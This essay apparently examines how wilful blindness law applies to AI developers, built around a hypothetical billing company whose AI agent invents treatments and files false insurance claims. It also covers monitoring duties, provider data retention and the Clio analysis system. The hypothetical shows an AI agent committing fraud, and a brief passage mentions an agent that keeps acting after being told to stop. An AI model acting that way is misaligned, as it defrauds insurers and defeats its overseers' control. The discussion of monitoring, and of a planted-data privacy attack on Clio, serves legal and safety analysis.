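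Carmen Heredia was driving from Nogales to Tucson, Arizona, with her mother, an aunt and her two children when the Border Patrol stopped her at a checkpoint. One agent noticed a very strong smell of perfume. Another searched the trunk and found 349 pounds of marijuana surrounded by dryer sheets. The car belonged to a different aunt, who had told Heredia that a detergent smell came from spilled fabric softener, which Heredia didn't believe. Heredia had also noticed that her mother was nervous and carrying a lot of cash, even though her mother wasn't working. But she testified that she began to suspect drugs only after the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

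Heredia argued that without a motive requirement, juries would convict people who had failed to investigate because it was unsafe or impractical. Ten of the fifteen judges disagreed and upheld her conviction. They held that it is enough for the defendant to be aware of a high probability that a fact is true and deliberately avoid learning the truth. They thought the word "deliberately" already protects such people, because a decision influenced by coercion, an emergency or "lack of meaningful choice" is not deliberate. This did not require the jury to acquit Heredia, because the jury did not have to believe her account of when she became suspicious.

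The exception is narrow. The majority said in a footnote that an innocent motive for staying ignorant does not cancel the knowledge element of a crime, just as it would not cancel any other element. Saving money or avoiding legal notice is neither coercion nor an emergency. Wanting to protect privacy would not normally be either, although a company might argue that it had no meaningful choice if the law prohibited the check.

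Judge Andrew Kleinfeld voted to uphold the conviction, but only because Heredia had not asked for a motive requirement at her trial. He thought the government should have to prove that defendants avoided confirming their suspicion so that they could deny knowledge if caught. Otherwise, he wrote, courts would impose a duty to investigate on people who intend no crime. A man who suspects that his mother has marijuana in her suitcase would have to rummage through her clothes before helping her carry it.

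Kleinfeld's other main example is closer to the situation of an AI developer. FedEx knows that some of the huge number of packages it carries very probably contain drugs. It doesn't open them all, because it wants to save time and money and avoid offending customers. Kleinfeld thought these reasons were innocent, but they fit none of the majority's exceptions, so the majority had apparently made the company a felon.

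The majority replied that if a tiny percentage of packages contain contraband, that does not make it highly probable that any particular package does. It added that a carrier could be liable, "and properly so", if it failed to investigate a package that leaked white powder. This answer protects FedEx because the odds for each package are low, not because saving time and money is a good reason for ignorance.

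The billing company is between these two situations. Any particular claim is very unlikely to be false, so the company resembles FedEx on an ordinary day. But the complaints point to a fault in the agent, which is more like the leaking package. The result again depends on whether the charge concerns one claim or the whole scheme.

Kleinfeld also noticed a tension in the majority's position. It excuses a driver who is too afraid for her safety to stop and look, but it holds that innocent motives are irrelevant, even though her fear is an innocent motive for not looking. Simons likewise finds the scope of the exception unclear. Even a court that rejects a motive requirement seems to end up accepting some reasons for not looking, and it then has to explain why others don't count.

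The four dissenting judges would have abandoned the wilful ignorance doctrine for this drug offence. They argued that Congress had written "knowingly or intentionally" into the statute, and that only Congress could add wilful ignorance.

### Do American courts still disagree?

In *Heredia*, the Ninth Circuit listed three other federal appeals courts (the Eighth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits) that required proof that the defendant's motive was to avoid liability. The disagreement between the circuits has since become less clear.

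One cause may be *Global-Tech*, in which the Supreme Court did not include motive among its two requirements for willful blindness. The Court did discuss motive when it turned to the evidence, saying it could not imagine why the fryer company's chief executive would have withheld information from his attorney except to make a later denial plausible. It thus treated motive as evidence of deliberate avoidance, not as a separate requirement. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *The New Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (2012), criminal courts soon began to refer to the decision, including the Eighth Circuit in 2011.

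Simons thinks that the differences between courts have narrowed, and names only the First and Eleventh Circuits as federal appeals courts that still appear to require the motive. The Eleventh Circuit said in *United States v. Crabtree* (2018) that the defendant must avoid the facts "in order to have a defense". But it has not been entirely consistent. In *United States v. Mathauda* (2014), which Simons also cites, it was enough for the government to prove that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the facts existed and consciously avoided learning them.

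The Eighth Circuit's position is less certain still. In *United States v. Jeffrey Bailey* (2025), a man drove a methamphetamine dealer from South Dakota to her supply in Arizona after she told him it was best not to ask questions. The court approved a wilful blindness instruction because the evidence showed that he either knew about the drugs or deliberately failed to inquire, and it did not mention a motive to avoid liability. It relied partly on a test from a 2004 decision of its own, so the looser approach is older than *Global-Tech*. But *Bailey* is unpublished, and the defendant had argued that there was too little evidence for the instruction, not that it should have mentioned motive. The case suggests that the Eighth Circuit no longer insists on proof of that motive, but it does not formally abolish the requirement.

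In the Ninth Circuit, the government still need not prove that the defendant wanted a defence against prosecution, according to the commentary on the circuit's model jury instruction, last updated in August 2026. The circuits therefore remain split, though less sharply than in 2007. A developer on trial in the Eleventh Circuit could still argue that the jury must find that it chose not to look in order to avoid liability, but that argument would fail in the Ninth Circuit.

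### Why should motive matter at all?

The *Heredia* majority's footnote draws on the general principle in criminal law that a good motive is not normally a defence. A man who deliberately kills a dying relative out of pity may still be guilty of murder, and someone who steals money to give to charity is still guilty of theft. Their motives might reduce their sentences, but they don't change which crimes were committed. If the same is true of wilful blindness, the reason in the manager's memo should not affect the company's guilt.

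Simons has an answer, because he reads the doctrine as requiring recklessness plus a culpable motive. A man who kills out of pity already has the intention that murder requires, so the prosecution need not discuss his reasons. A wilfully blind person has only a suspicion, so Simons also requires a culpable reason for not confirming it. If the reason is innocent, the prosecution has not proved the equivalent of knowledge, so the person has not used a good motive to escape liability for a knowing crime. He can still be guilty of any offence for which recklessness is enough.

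Some other criminal offences also depend on a person's further aims. Burglary traditionally requires that the intruder entered the building to commit a crime inside, so someone who broke in to get out of the snow is not a burglar.

The majority requires the jury to find deliberate avoidance, presumably because avoidance makes a person's conduct worse. It is hard to say how much worse without asking why he avoided finding out. The majority could reply that nothing further is needed, since a person who is aware of a high probability already has enough information for the law to treat him as knowing. But if that were the whole explanation, the jury would not need to find deliberate avoidance. A driver who strongly suspected that there were drugs in a sealed compartment, but had no means of opening it, would have just as much information as one who chose not to open it.

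Simons suggests that courts could require a motive of escaping liability, or could more broadly require that the defendant chose not to investigate "for a highly culpable reason". The broader requirement would cover a manager who wanted to keep the income from a suspected fraud, and it could exclude Hellman's lawyer. But juries would have to decide for themselves which reasons are highly culpable, and a company could not be sure in advance how they would judge an ordinary business decision to save $15,000.

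## Should refusing to look be a separate and lesser offence?

When a jury relies on wilful blindness, it convicts the defendant of the same crime as someone who knew, and he faces the same range of sentences. On the lesser-offence view, that is the wrong crime, and the law should punish the billing company for refusing to find out whether its agent was inventing treatments. A separate statute would cover that refusal, with a lighter punishment than if the company had read the charts and carried on.

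### The argument from legality

Under the principle of legality, a court may punish people only for what the law already makes criminal. Husak and Callender contrast this with a Nazi provision that told judges, when no statute covered an act, to punish it under whichever law fitted best. Lawyers usually invoke the principle when they doubt that the defendant's act was a crime at all, as in the English case of a man charged with conspiring to corrupt public morals by publishing a directory of prostitutes. Husak and Callender extend it to the defendant's state of mind, arguing that if a statute requires knowledge, a court should not convict someone who only had a suspicion, however much he is to blame.

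Husak and Callender compare a courier who is wilfully ignorant of what he carries to a gunman who shoots at someone and misses. Many theorists think the gunman is as culpable as one who kills, because only luck separates them. Even if that is true, no court could convict him of murder, because murder requires a death. Husak and Callender think convicting the courier of knowing possession is a similar mistake, because the court accepts equal blame in place of the knowledge the statute requires. Their argument would therefore still apply if Yaffe had proved that the billing company is as culpable as one that knew.

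The argument assumes that a wilfully ignorant person really is ignorant. Husak and Callender defend this with an example in which Smith and Jones each believe, on the same evidence, that a gem is a diamond. Smith has no way to test it. Jones could check whether it scratches his ruby, but he doesn't because he doesn't want to know. Refusing to check gives Jones no more evidence than Smith has, so if Smith doesn't know that the gem is a diamond, neither does Jones. Similarly, the manager who turned down the chart sample still had only a 70% suspicion afterwards.

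As Husak and Callender accept, some people who claim ignorance do know, because the evidence that made them avoid looking was already strong enough to give them knowledge. A courier who overhears what is in his suitcase knows without opening it. A prosecutor can then prove knowledge in the ordinary way, without a special doctrine.

One purpose of the legality principle is to give people fair notice of what is criminal. Husak and Callender concede that a person who avoids the truth to keep a defence can hardly complain of a lack of notice, because he is well aware that the offence exists. They are more concerned that judges will stretch the law under political pressure. When they wrote in 1994, most recent convictions of wilfully ignorant people were for drug offences, and the *Jewell* majority had appealed to the "growing menace" of drug abuse. They ask whether anyone would want to stop convicting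 such people once the menace stopped growing. They didn't discuss AI, but public alarm about chatbots could put similar pressure on courts.

A defender of the doctrine could reply that "knowingly" has long had this wider meaning. Husak and Callender themselves quote a 1954 article that traced the idea back almost a century in English cases, and a legislature that used the word against that background may have meant to include wilful blindness. But the doctrine was less well received in the United States until the 1960s, so the defender would need evidence about each statute. Simons notes that courts have largely left this question unexamined, and he sets it aside too.

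A legislature avoids the legality problem when it writes willful blindness into the statute. A 1988 federal drug law, for example, let an owner avoid forfeiting a vehicle by showing that the offence took place without his "knowledge, consent, or willful blindness". Husak and Callender still object to using that wording to define crimes, because people who knew and people who refused to find out would be guilty of the same offence.

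### Recklessness or a duty to find out?

The law professor Ira Robbins argued in 1990 that deliberate ignorance is recklessness, not knowledge. He proposed that legislatures amend particular crimes to include recklessness or a specific provision on deliberate ignorance. The state could then convict people like Jewell without "manipulating the definition of knowledge to achieve a desired but unwarranted result".

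If recklessness were enough, a prosecutor would have a much easier case against the billing company, because the manager consciously ran a 70% risk that the agent was committing fraud. The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone avoided the truth, and the reason in the memo would hardly matter. Even an excellent reason for not reading charts doesn't explain why the company let the agent keep filing when it could have switched it off.

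Husak and Callender agree that every wilfully ignorant person is reckless, but they think that making recklessness enough for conviction would catch too many other people. In 1922 the Supreme Court held that a person could violate the federal narcotics law without knowing that he had a narcotic. Almost all states later adopted a uniform statute that required knowledge. Husak and Callender think the most plausible explanation is that legislators wanted to avoid punishing innocent people. They give the example of companies that import lawful goods from drug-producing countries and must realise that smugglers may hide drugs in their shipments. If reckless possession were a crime, these companies might have to spend a great deal on searches to be safe from prosecution.

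AI developers are in a comparable position, because any company whose model serves many customers must realise that some of its output may be unlawful. The definition of recklessness gives them some protection, since the risk must be unjustifiable. But they would not know in advance which risks a jury would consider unjustifiable.

Husak and Callender therefore propose a new offence. A person who suspects, with good reason, that he is carrying out the act a crime involves would have to take reasonable steps to learn the facts. If he deliberately failed to, he would be guilty of that failure rather than of knowing possession or fraud, and his sentence would presumably be lower. A courier who refused to open a suspicious suitcase would be guilty whether it held drugs or only clothes.

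The billing company would commit this offence if it turned down the 300-chart sample while its agent kept filing claims, and if it had the motive that Husak and Callender require. Neither the 30% chance that the agent was honest nor the tiny chance that any particular claim was false would be a defence, because the company would be prosecuted for refusing to check despite its suspicion about the agent.

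The drawback of this rule is that a court could convict a company whose agent never filed a false claim. Similarly, the law already punishes drunk drivers who get home safely. Husak and Callender also expect such convictions to be rare, because it would be very difficult to prove that someone was wilfully ignorant of something that wasn't true.

They leave open how much a person must do, answering only "Perhaps" to whether Jewell should have had to search for secret compartments. A court would have the same trouble with a developer that ran a weak check and stopped there, but at least the argument would be about which checks were reasonable rather than whether ignorance can be a kind of knowledge.

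Part of their case for leniency doesn't apply to AI developers. They observe that wilfully ignorant defendants are usually drug "mules" with a small part in someone else's scheme, since organisers can hardly stay ignorant of their own schemes. They cite a proposal by the legal scholar Paul Robinson to punish participants half or two-thirds as severely as organisers. The billing company's part isn't small, because it runs the agent and collects a fee on every claim. It therefore deserves a lower penalty than a company that had knowledge only if suspicion is less culpable than knowledge, and Sarch and Yaffe disagree about whether it is.

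### Where would the reason come in?

Husak and Callender build their motive condition into the offence, so the billing company would be guilty only if it wanted to avoid legal notice. This is an odd limit for a duty to inspect, because the insurers need the inspection just as much in all three versions of the case.

A legislature could leave motive out of the definition of the offence and allow a defence of reasonable excuse. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company had a well-founded suspicion and refused an available check, and the company could then try to justify the refusal. As in Hellman's justification account, the defence would depend on whether the reason was good enough. The legislature would have to decide who bears the burden of proof on the excuse, and whether a company can rely on an excuse that nobody thought of at the time.

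Alternatively, the reason could affect only the sentence. The company would be guilty in all three versions, but a judge could impose a small fine for a sincere mistake about privacy and a large one for a plan to keep evidence out of the files. This fits the general principle the *Heredia* majority relied on, that a good motive doesn't cancel guilt. This approach would be harsh on a company whose reason was sound, because it can lose customers and contracts because of a conviction, even if the fine is small.

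A company's reason for not checking would be difficult to exclude altogether. As long as the duty is to take *reasonable* steps, whether the company had to carry out a check depends partly on the check's cost and its intrusion on patients. To exclude these arguments, a legislature or regulator would have to require a specific check, such as making every billing company compare 300 claims a month with patients' charts.

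### Laws that already require companies to look

Some industries already have duties of this kind. American banks must run programmes to detect money laundering whether or not they suspect a particular customer. In 2024, TD Bank's American business pleaded guilty to offences that included failing to maintain an adequate programme.

The European Union's AI Act has the closest equivalent for AI. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A provider could delay its duty to report by collecting no data and so staying unaware of incidents, but it would then breach its duty to monitor.

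These duties do not yet have much practical effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, the requirements might not cover the billing agent, because the listed uses for health insurance are pricing and risk assessment, not filing claims. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents.

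Two American state laws, which the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan summarises in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), require less inspection. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to publish a framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to implement written safety protocols to prevent "critical harm". Both laws cover some cases in which a model, without meaningful human involvement, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

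Neither law requires developers to sample a deployed model's ordinary work for signs of crime. Both mainly require plans and reports of certain serious incidents. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a published promise to monitor a model has some force, but the developer chooses what to promise. The California law also focuses on disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. At $800,000 a month, the billing agent would take about 104 years to cause $1 billion in damage.

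A monitoring duty is stricter in one way than Husak and Callender's offence, because it applies before anyone suspects anything. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish between a company that forgot to monitor its model and one that chose not to because it feared what it would find. A legislature that thinks the second company deserves more blame would need to add an offence, or a heavier penalty, for refusing to look once a suspicion has arisen.

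### Extra damages for developers that do not investigate

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making some developers pay more than compensation when they lose a civil lawsuit, partly because he thinks ordinary liability discourages developers from investigating. A developer would pay the extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm or, in an alternative version, had not taken reasonable measures to do so. It could also pay extra for failing to hire competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of harm periodically. If the harm was catastrophic, its officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire them.

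None of these proposals requires proof that the developer suspected anything. Under the stricter version, a developer that searched carefully and found nothing could pay the same extra damages as one that refused to search. The version based on reasonable measures is much closer to Husak and Callender's duty, and it would let a developer argue that privacy or cost made a particular check unreasonable.

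The extra damages depend on somebody first winning a lawsuit, which could be difficult in the billing-agent case because the insurers have lost only money. As Ramakrishnan explains, negligence law generally offers no remedy for purely financial losses. He thinks courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that commit fraud. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he was especially likely to commit fraud. The complaints about the billing agent could likewise show that its developer knew or should have known of the risk, if a court were willing to compare supervising software with supervising an employee.

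Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove a developer's incentive not to investigate. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their models' risks, and must give government officials or independent firms the power to check that they are doing so before anyone is harmed.

### Florida's proposed criminal penalties

In September 2026 James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general whose office is investigating OpenAI, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the law could apply to any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system, including one with practical control over its training or safety settings. Courts could impose fines, order payments to victims and appoint monitors.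 A company could also have to suspend its activity in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, or how involved it would have to be, to face penalties. There was no draft bill when WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) appeared on 9 September. Legislators will not consider one before March 2027 unless the governor or legislative leaders call a special session.

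How the law treats a developer that refuses to look will depend on which mental state the bill requires, and that has not been specified. If the bill requires knowledge, prosecutors will have to argue wilful blindness and deal with the disputes about that doctrine. If it requires no mental state, ignorance will be no defence, but a company that inspected its model every week and missed a crime would be as guilty as one that refused to inspect it, unless the law gave credit for trying. A bill based on Husak and Callender's duty would avoid both problems, but Uthmeier has not proposed one.

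### Would a lower penalty make ignorance cheap?

The main practical objection to a lesser offence is that companies might choose not to look and accept the lower penalty. Suppose the billing company expects $20 million in future profit from its agent, and would lose all of it if it found fraud and stopped. There is a 70% chance of fraud. If there is fraud and the company doesn't look, there is a 50% chance that prosecutors will convict the company. For simplicity, assume that a convicted company pays the penalty but keeps its profit, and ignore the $15,000 cost of the sample.

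| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Look, and stop if there is fraud | 0.7 × $20 million = $14 million |
| Refuse, with the $50 million penalty for knowledge | 0.7 × 0.5 × $50 million = $17.5 million |
| Refuse, with a $10 million penalty for ignorance | 0.7 × 0.5 × $10 million = $3.5 million |

A company that cares only about money would look if ignorance carried the same penalty as knowledge, but would refuse if ignorance carried the lower penalty. The break-even penalty is the profit at stake divided by the chance of conviction, or $20 million / 0.5 = $40 million. At that penalty, a company with a 70% suspicion expects to lose $14 million whether it refuses to look (0.7 × 0.5 × $40 million) or looks (0.7 × $20 million). The break-even penalty would also be $40 million for a company with a 20% suspicion, because the level of suspicion changes both expected losses by the same proportion.

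Husak and Callender's version would lower the break-even penalty, because it also punishes companies whose suspicions were unfounded. If prosecutors were as likely to convict a company whose agent was honest as one whose agent was dishonest, the company would face a 50% chance of the penalty overall, and $28 million would be enough. That assumption is optimistic, since an honest agent leaves no victims to complain. If the chance of conviction in those cases were only 10%, the break-even penalty would be about $37 million.

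Supporters of a lesser offence can reply that it would be easier to prove. Suppose that prosecutors who must prove knowledge, or something equivalent, convict only 30% of the companies whose agents are committing fraud. Even with a $50 million penalty, refusing to look then costs the company an expected $10.5 million, and it will prefer not to look. If prosecutors had to prove only a well-founded suspicion and a refused check, they might convict 80%. A $30 million penalty would then make the expected cost of refusing $16.8 million, so the lower penalty would be the better deterrent.

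This reply does not work for a $10 million penalty. Even if conviction were certain whenever there was fraud, refusing to look would have an expected cost of only $7 million, half that of looking. Better proof can be enough only if the penalty exceeds the $20 million profit.

One solution is to separate the punishment from the profit by confiscating the $20 million and adding a $10 million fine, so a convicted company would lose $30 million. Looking would then be cheaper whenever the chance of conviction was above two-thirds. The fine could still be smaller than the fine for knowledge, because confiscation only takes back the company's gain and need not reflect its degree of blame.

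A lesser offence might also benefit companies that did know. If there is no record of what a manager knew, prosecutors may accept a guilty plea to refusing to look because they are not sure they can prove the more serious offence. Under the present doctrine, such a company gains less by feigning ignorance, since a jury can convict it of the same crime either way. If a legislature created the lesser offence, the penalty for knowing would therefore need to be high enough, and prosecutions for it frequent enough, that companies could not count on such a deal.

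## Does protecting users' privacy excuse a refusal to look?

Privacy is the most respectable reason the manager could give in the memo, because it concerns people outside the company. If the billing company accepts its staff's proposal, reviewers will open 300 patients' charts. Even if the agent is inventing treatments, only about three of the 300 claims will be false, so for every invented treatment they find, the reviewers will look through the charts of about 99 patients whose claims were genuine. Those charts may record an abortion, an addiction or a psychiatric illness that the patient confided to a doctor rather than a software company.

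Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that users share sensitive personal and business information with AI assistants, and that people who review conversations may come across distressing material. Inspection can also harm users whose conversations nobody reads. If they expect an employee to read their messages, they may stop asking about their symptoms or debts, much as patients might avoid a doctor who treated them as suspects.

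Duties of confidentiality strengthen the argument, but they seldom rule out every check. In the United States, the federal health privacy rules under HIPAA let doctors' practices use patient records for auditing and fraud detection. A contractor such as the billing company can do this for them if its contract allows it. The rules generally require both to use no more information than the task needs, and the European Union's data protection law has a similar requirement. These laws mostly affect how a company inspects records. A manager who cited confidentiality would have to identify a rule or contract term that prohibited the 300-chart sample, and explain why the company didn't ask the practices for permission.

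### What providers can check without keeping prompts

Many businesses will use an AI model only if its provider doesn't keep their data. By default, when other companies' software uses its models, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days so it can look for abuse. The logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep this content after processing a request.

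Automated checks still run under zero data retention, but they have examined each interaction separately. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), some serious risks can be seen only across several interactions, such as an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. In August 2026 the company previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

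OpenAI's current options differ in what it keeps and who can look at it:

| Arrangement | Where the content goes | Checking that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | Abuse monitoring using the logs |
| Zero data retention | OpenAI doesn't keep it | Automated checks of single interactions |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | Automated checks across interactions |
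| Private Retention | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's systems | Automated checks, with no human review unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its classifiers flag | Human review of flagged content |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if a classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

Encrypting stored prompts is different from encrypting messages between two people. A messaging company can deliver a message it cannot read, but an AI model normally has to process readable text to answer it. The provider can run a classifier at that point, even if its staff can never read the text afterwards.

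Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that from June 2026 it would keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. It explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests. By default its staff could not read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could open those its systems flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

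Business customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company was backing away from it and that a new safeguards system would eventually give these customers the protections of zero retention. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

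A provider that keeps no prompts can therefore still do some inspection, and it may be able to regain some of what it gave up. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". That phrase may not cover billing fraud. But a provider with such a clause can't claim that its contracts always prevent it from investigating serious suspicions. Declining to use the clause after a suspicion arises might count as a refusal to look, but agreeing to zero retention beforehand does not.

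Customers with zero retention can still see their own data, and OpenAI makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. If the billing company had built its agent on an OpenAI model under such an agreement, OpenAI might be unable to read the claims, but the billing company would still have them. Medical confidentiality also does not always require zero retention. OpenAI lets customers who have signed its healthcare agreement process patient information under some arrangements in which OpenAI keeps data.

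### Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's cloud use

In 2025 Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud and AI services without opening the customer's files. Employees and members of the public had raised concerns about reports that the military was using the services to target civilians in Gaza. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people there. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also could not see the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud, which other companies provided.

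On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this use. The company said the new allegations were precise enough to merit a full review, which it assigned to the law firm Covington & Burling.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. He said the review had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. These records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's storage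 and AI services. Smith also acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was permitted. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirmed that the findings had not changed and that neither the company nor its lawyers had opened the ministry's content. The drawback, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* observes, is that nobody examined what the military data contained.

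Microsoft carried out two reviews, so it did not refuse to look. But the first found nothing wrong, and the second began only after journalists supplied details. A company that relies on its own business records may miss what an outsider with access to the content can see.

The billing company would probably learn less from business records than Microsoft did. A large collection of phone calls shows up in a customer's storage use, but 2,000 invented treatments would add only about 1% to the monthly number of claims, an increase that ordinary variation could easily hide. Microsoft's decision to disable services is a more useful precedent. The billing company could suspend its agent and ask the practices to confirm that their claims were genuine, without anyone at the company having to open a chart.

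### When did encryption become wilful blindness?

An American court has considered the case of Aimster, an internet service that let people copy music files from one another's computers. Aimster encrypted its users' communications to keep itself from seeing which songs they copied. Record companies sued it for contributing to copyright infringement, and Aimster argued that it lacked the knowledge required for liability.

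The Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, where Posner (2003) wrote for the court that "willful blindness is knowledge, in copyright law". In his view, Aimster's owner, John Deep, must have strongly suspected that users were infringing copyright, and could not escape liability by using encryption to avoid finding out. Pinsent Masons' *Anonymity no defence for P2P service Madster* reports that Aimster also argued, unsuccessfully, that monitoring would have broken laws against interception.

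Posner did not condemn encryption itself. He noted that it fosters privacy, which he called both a social benefit and a source of social costs, and that AOL was testing an encrypted version of its messaging service. A company would not be liable merely because some of its customers used an encrypted service to infringe copyright, but encryption did not give immunity to a company that would otherwise be liable.

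There was plenty of other evidence against Aimster. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples of what to share. For $4.95 a month, members of Club Aimster could download the 40 songs most popular among its members with a single click, and these songs were always under copyright. The company had produced no evidence that anyone had used the service lawfully.

The decision is a limited guide to crimes committed through AI. It was a civil case at a preliminary stage, so the court decided only that the record companies would probably win. Posner also noted that in copyright law, a defendant may be liable if it should have known of the infringement. The Supreme Court adopted a stricter definition of willful blindness eight years later, in *Global-Tech*.

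Posner's reasoning about encryption is still useful because it depends on what the encryption did for users. He held that if unlawful uses are substantial, a provider must show that eliminating or greatly reducing them would have been disproportionately costly. Aimster hadn't shown that encryption "effective against the service provider itself" added important value or saved significant cost. Encrypting files only against outsiders would have protected users from eavesdroppers while still letting Aimster see what was being shared. Princeton CITP's *Aimster Loses* likewise asks why the company chose a design that kept it from seeing its own traffic.

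AI providers can answer this question better than Aimster could. A provider's employees could misuse stored prompts, outsiders could steal them, or a court could order the provider to hand them over, so customers benefit if the provider never has them. The objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule, which takes this protection away, suggest that businesses value it.

The billing company would also have a good reason for not reading its claims records if the practices had insisted on encryption before they signed up. Its reason would be much weaker if it had encrypted the records after the complaints arrived, without being asked. Even a good reason for encryption only explains why the company can't read the records, and the company still needs a reason for not checking the agent in some other way.

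### How privacy-preserving analysis works

A privacy reason counts as necessary here if every available check that could settle the suspicion would seriously intrude on users. Developers will find this harder to show than they once did, because researchers have developed ways to study AI use without people reading individual conversations.

Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, is an early example. It works in five main steps:

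1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details.
2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
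5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group. Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned them to the right categories with 94% accuracy. They found no private information in the final summaries produced from 5,000 real conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

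Clio protects users' privacy less when Anthropic uses it to catch misuse. In those runs, the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts, and a few designated employees can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic used Clio this way to find networks of automated accounts producing spam and sexually explicit material.

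The billing company suspects its own agent, not any particular patient or doctor, so it doesn't need that kind of result. A reliable estimate of how often the agent invents treatments would be enough to decide whether to switch it off.

By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. When the system reveals violations of Anthropic's policies, the company passes the aggregated findings to its safeguards team.

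Before publishing the data, Anthropic asked a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the testers had two weeks and could not identify anyone, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

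Other researchers are less confident. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations. They showed that an attacker who knew a little about a person and could plant conversations in the data could often make the summaries reveal that person's illness. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that protections of this kind need formal mathematical guarantees, which some newer systems provide.

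### What these methods miss

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single extreme case of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio does not cover customers with zero-retention agreements.

It also covers only what is in the conversations, not what happens in the world. The same limit would be a serious problem for the billing company if it summarised the claims alone. An invented blood test looks just like a real one on a claim form, so thousands of false claims could be grouped under an ordinary label like "routine laboratory tests". To find them, the company would have to compare each claim with the patient's chart.

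Badly worded questions can produce misleading results too. Anthropic warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however minor, and recommends letting it answer that nothing is notable. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers therefore tried their questions first on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading results on conversations with Claude.

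### Could the billing company check without reading charts?

The simplest private check needs no new technology, because the practices' own staff already have access to the charts. The company could send each practice a few randomly chosen claims, 300 in all, and ask how many had no matching treatment. The sample would have the same 95% chance of including a false claim, and nobody new would see a patient's record. But the practices receive the money from false claims, so some might not report them. The company could reduce that risk by having an independent auditor repeat part of the check.

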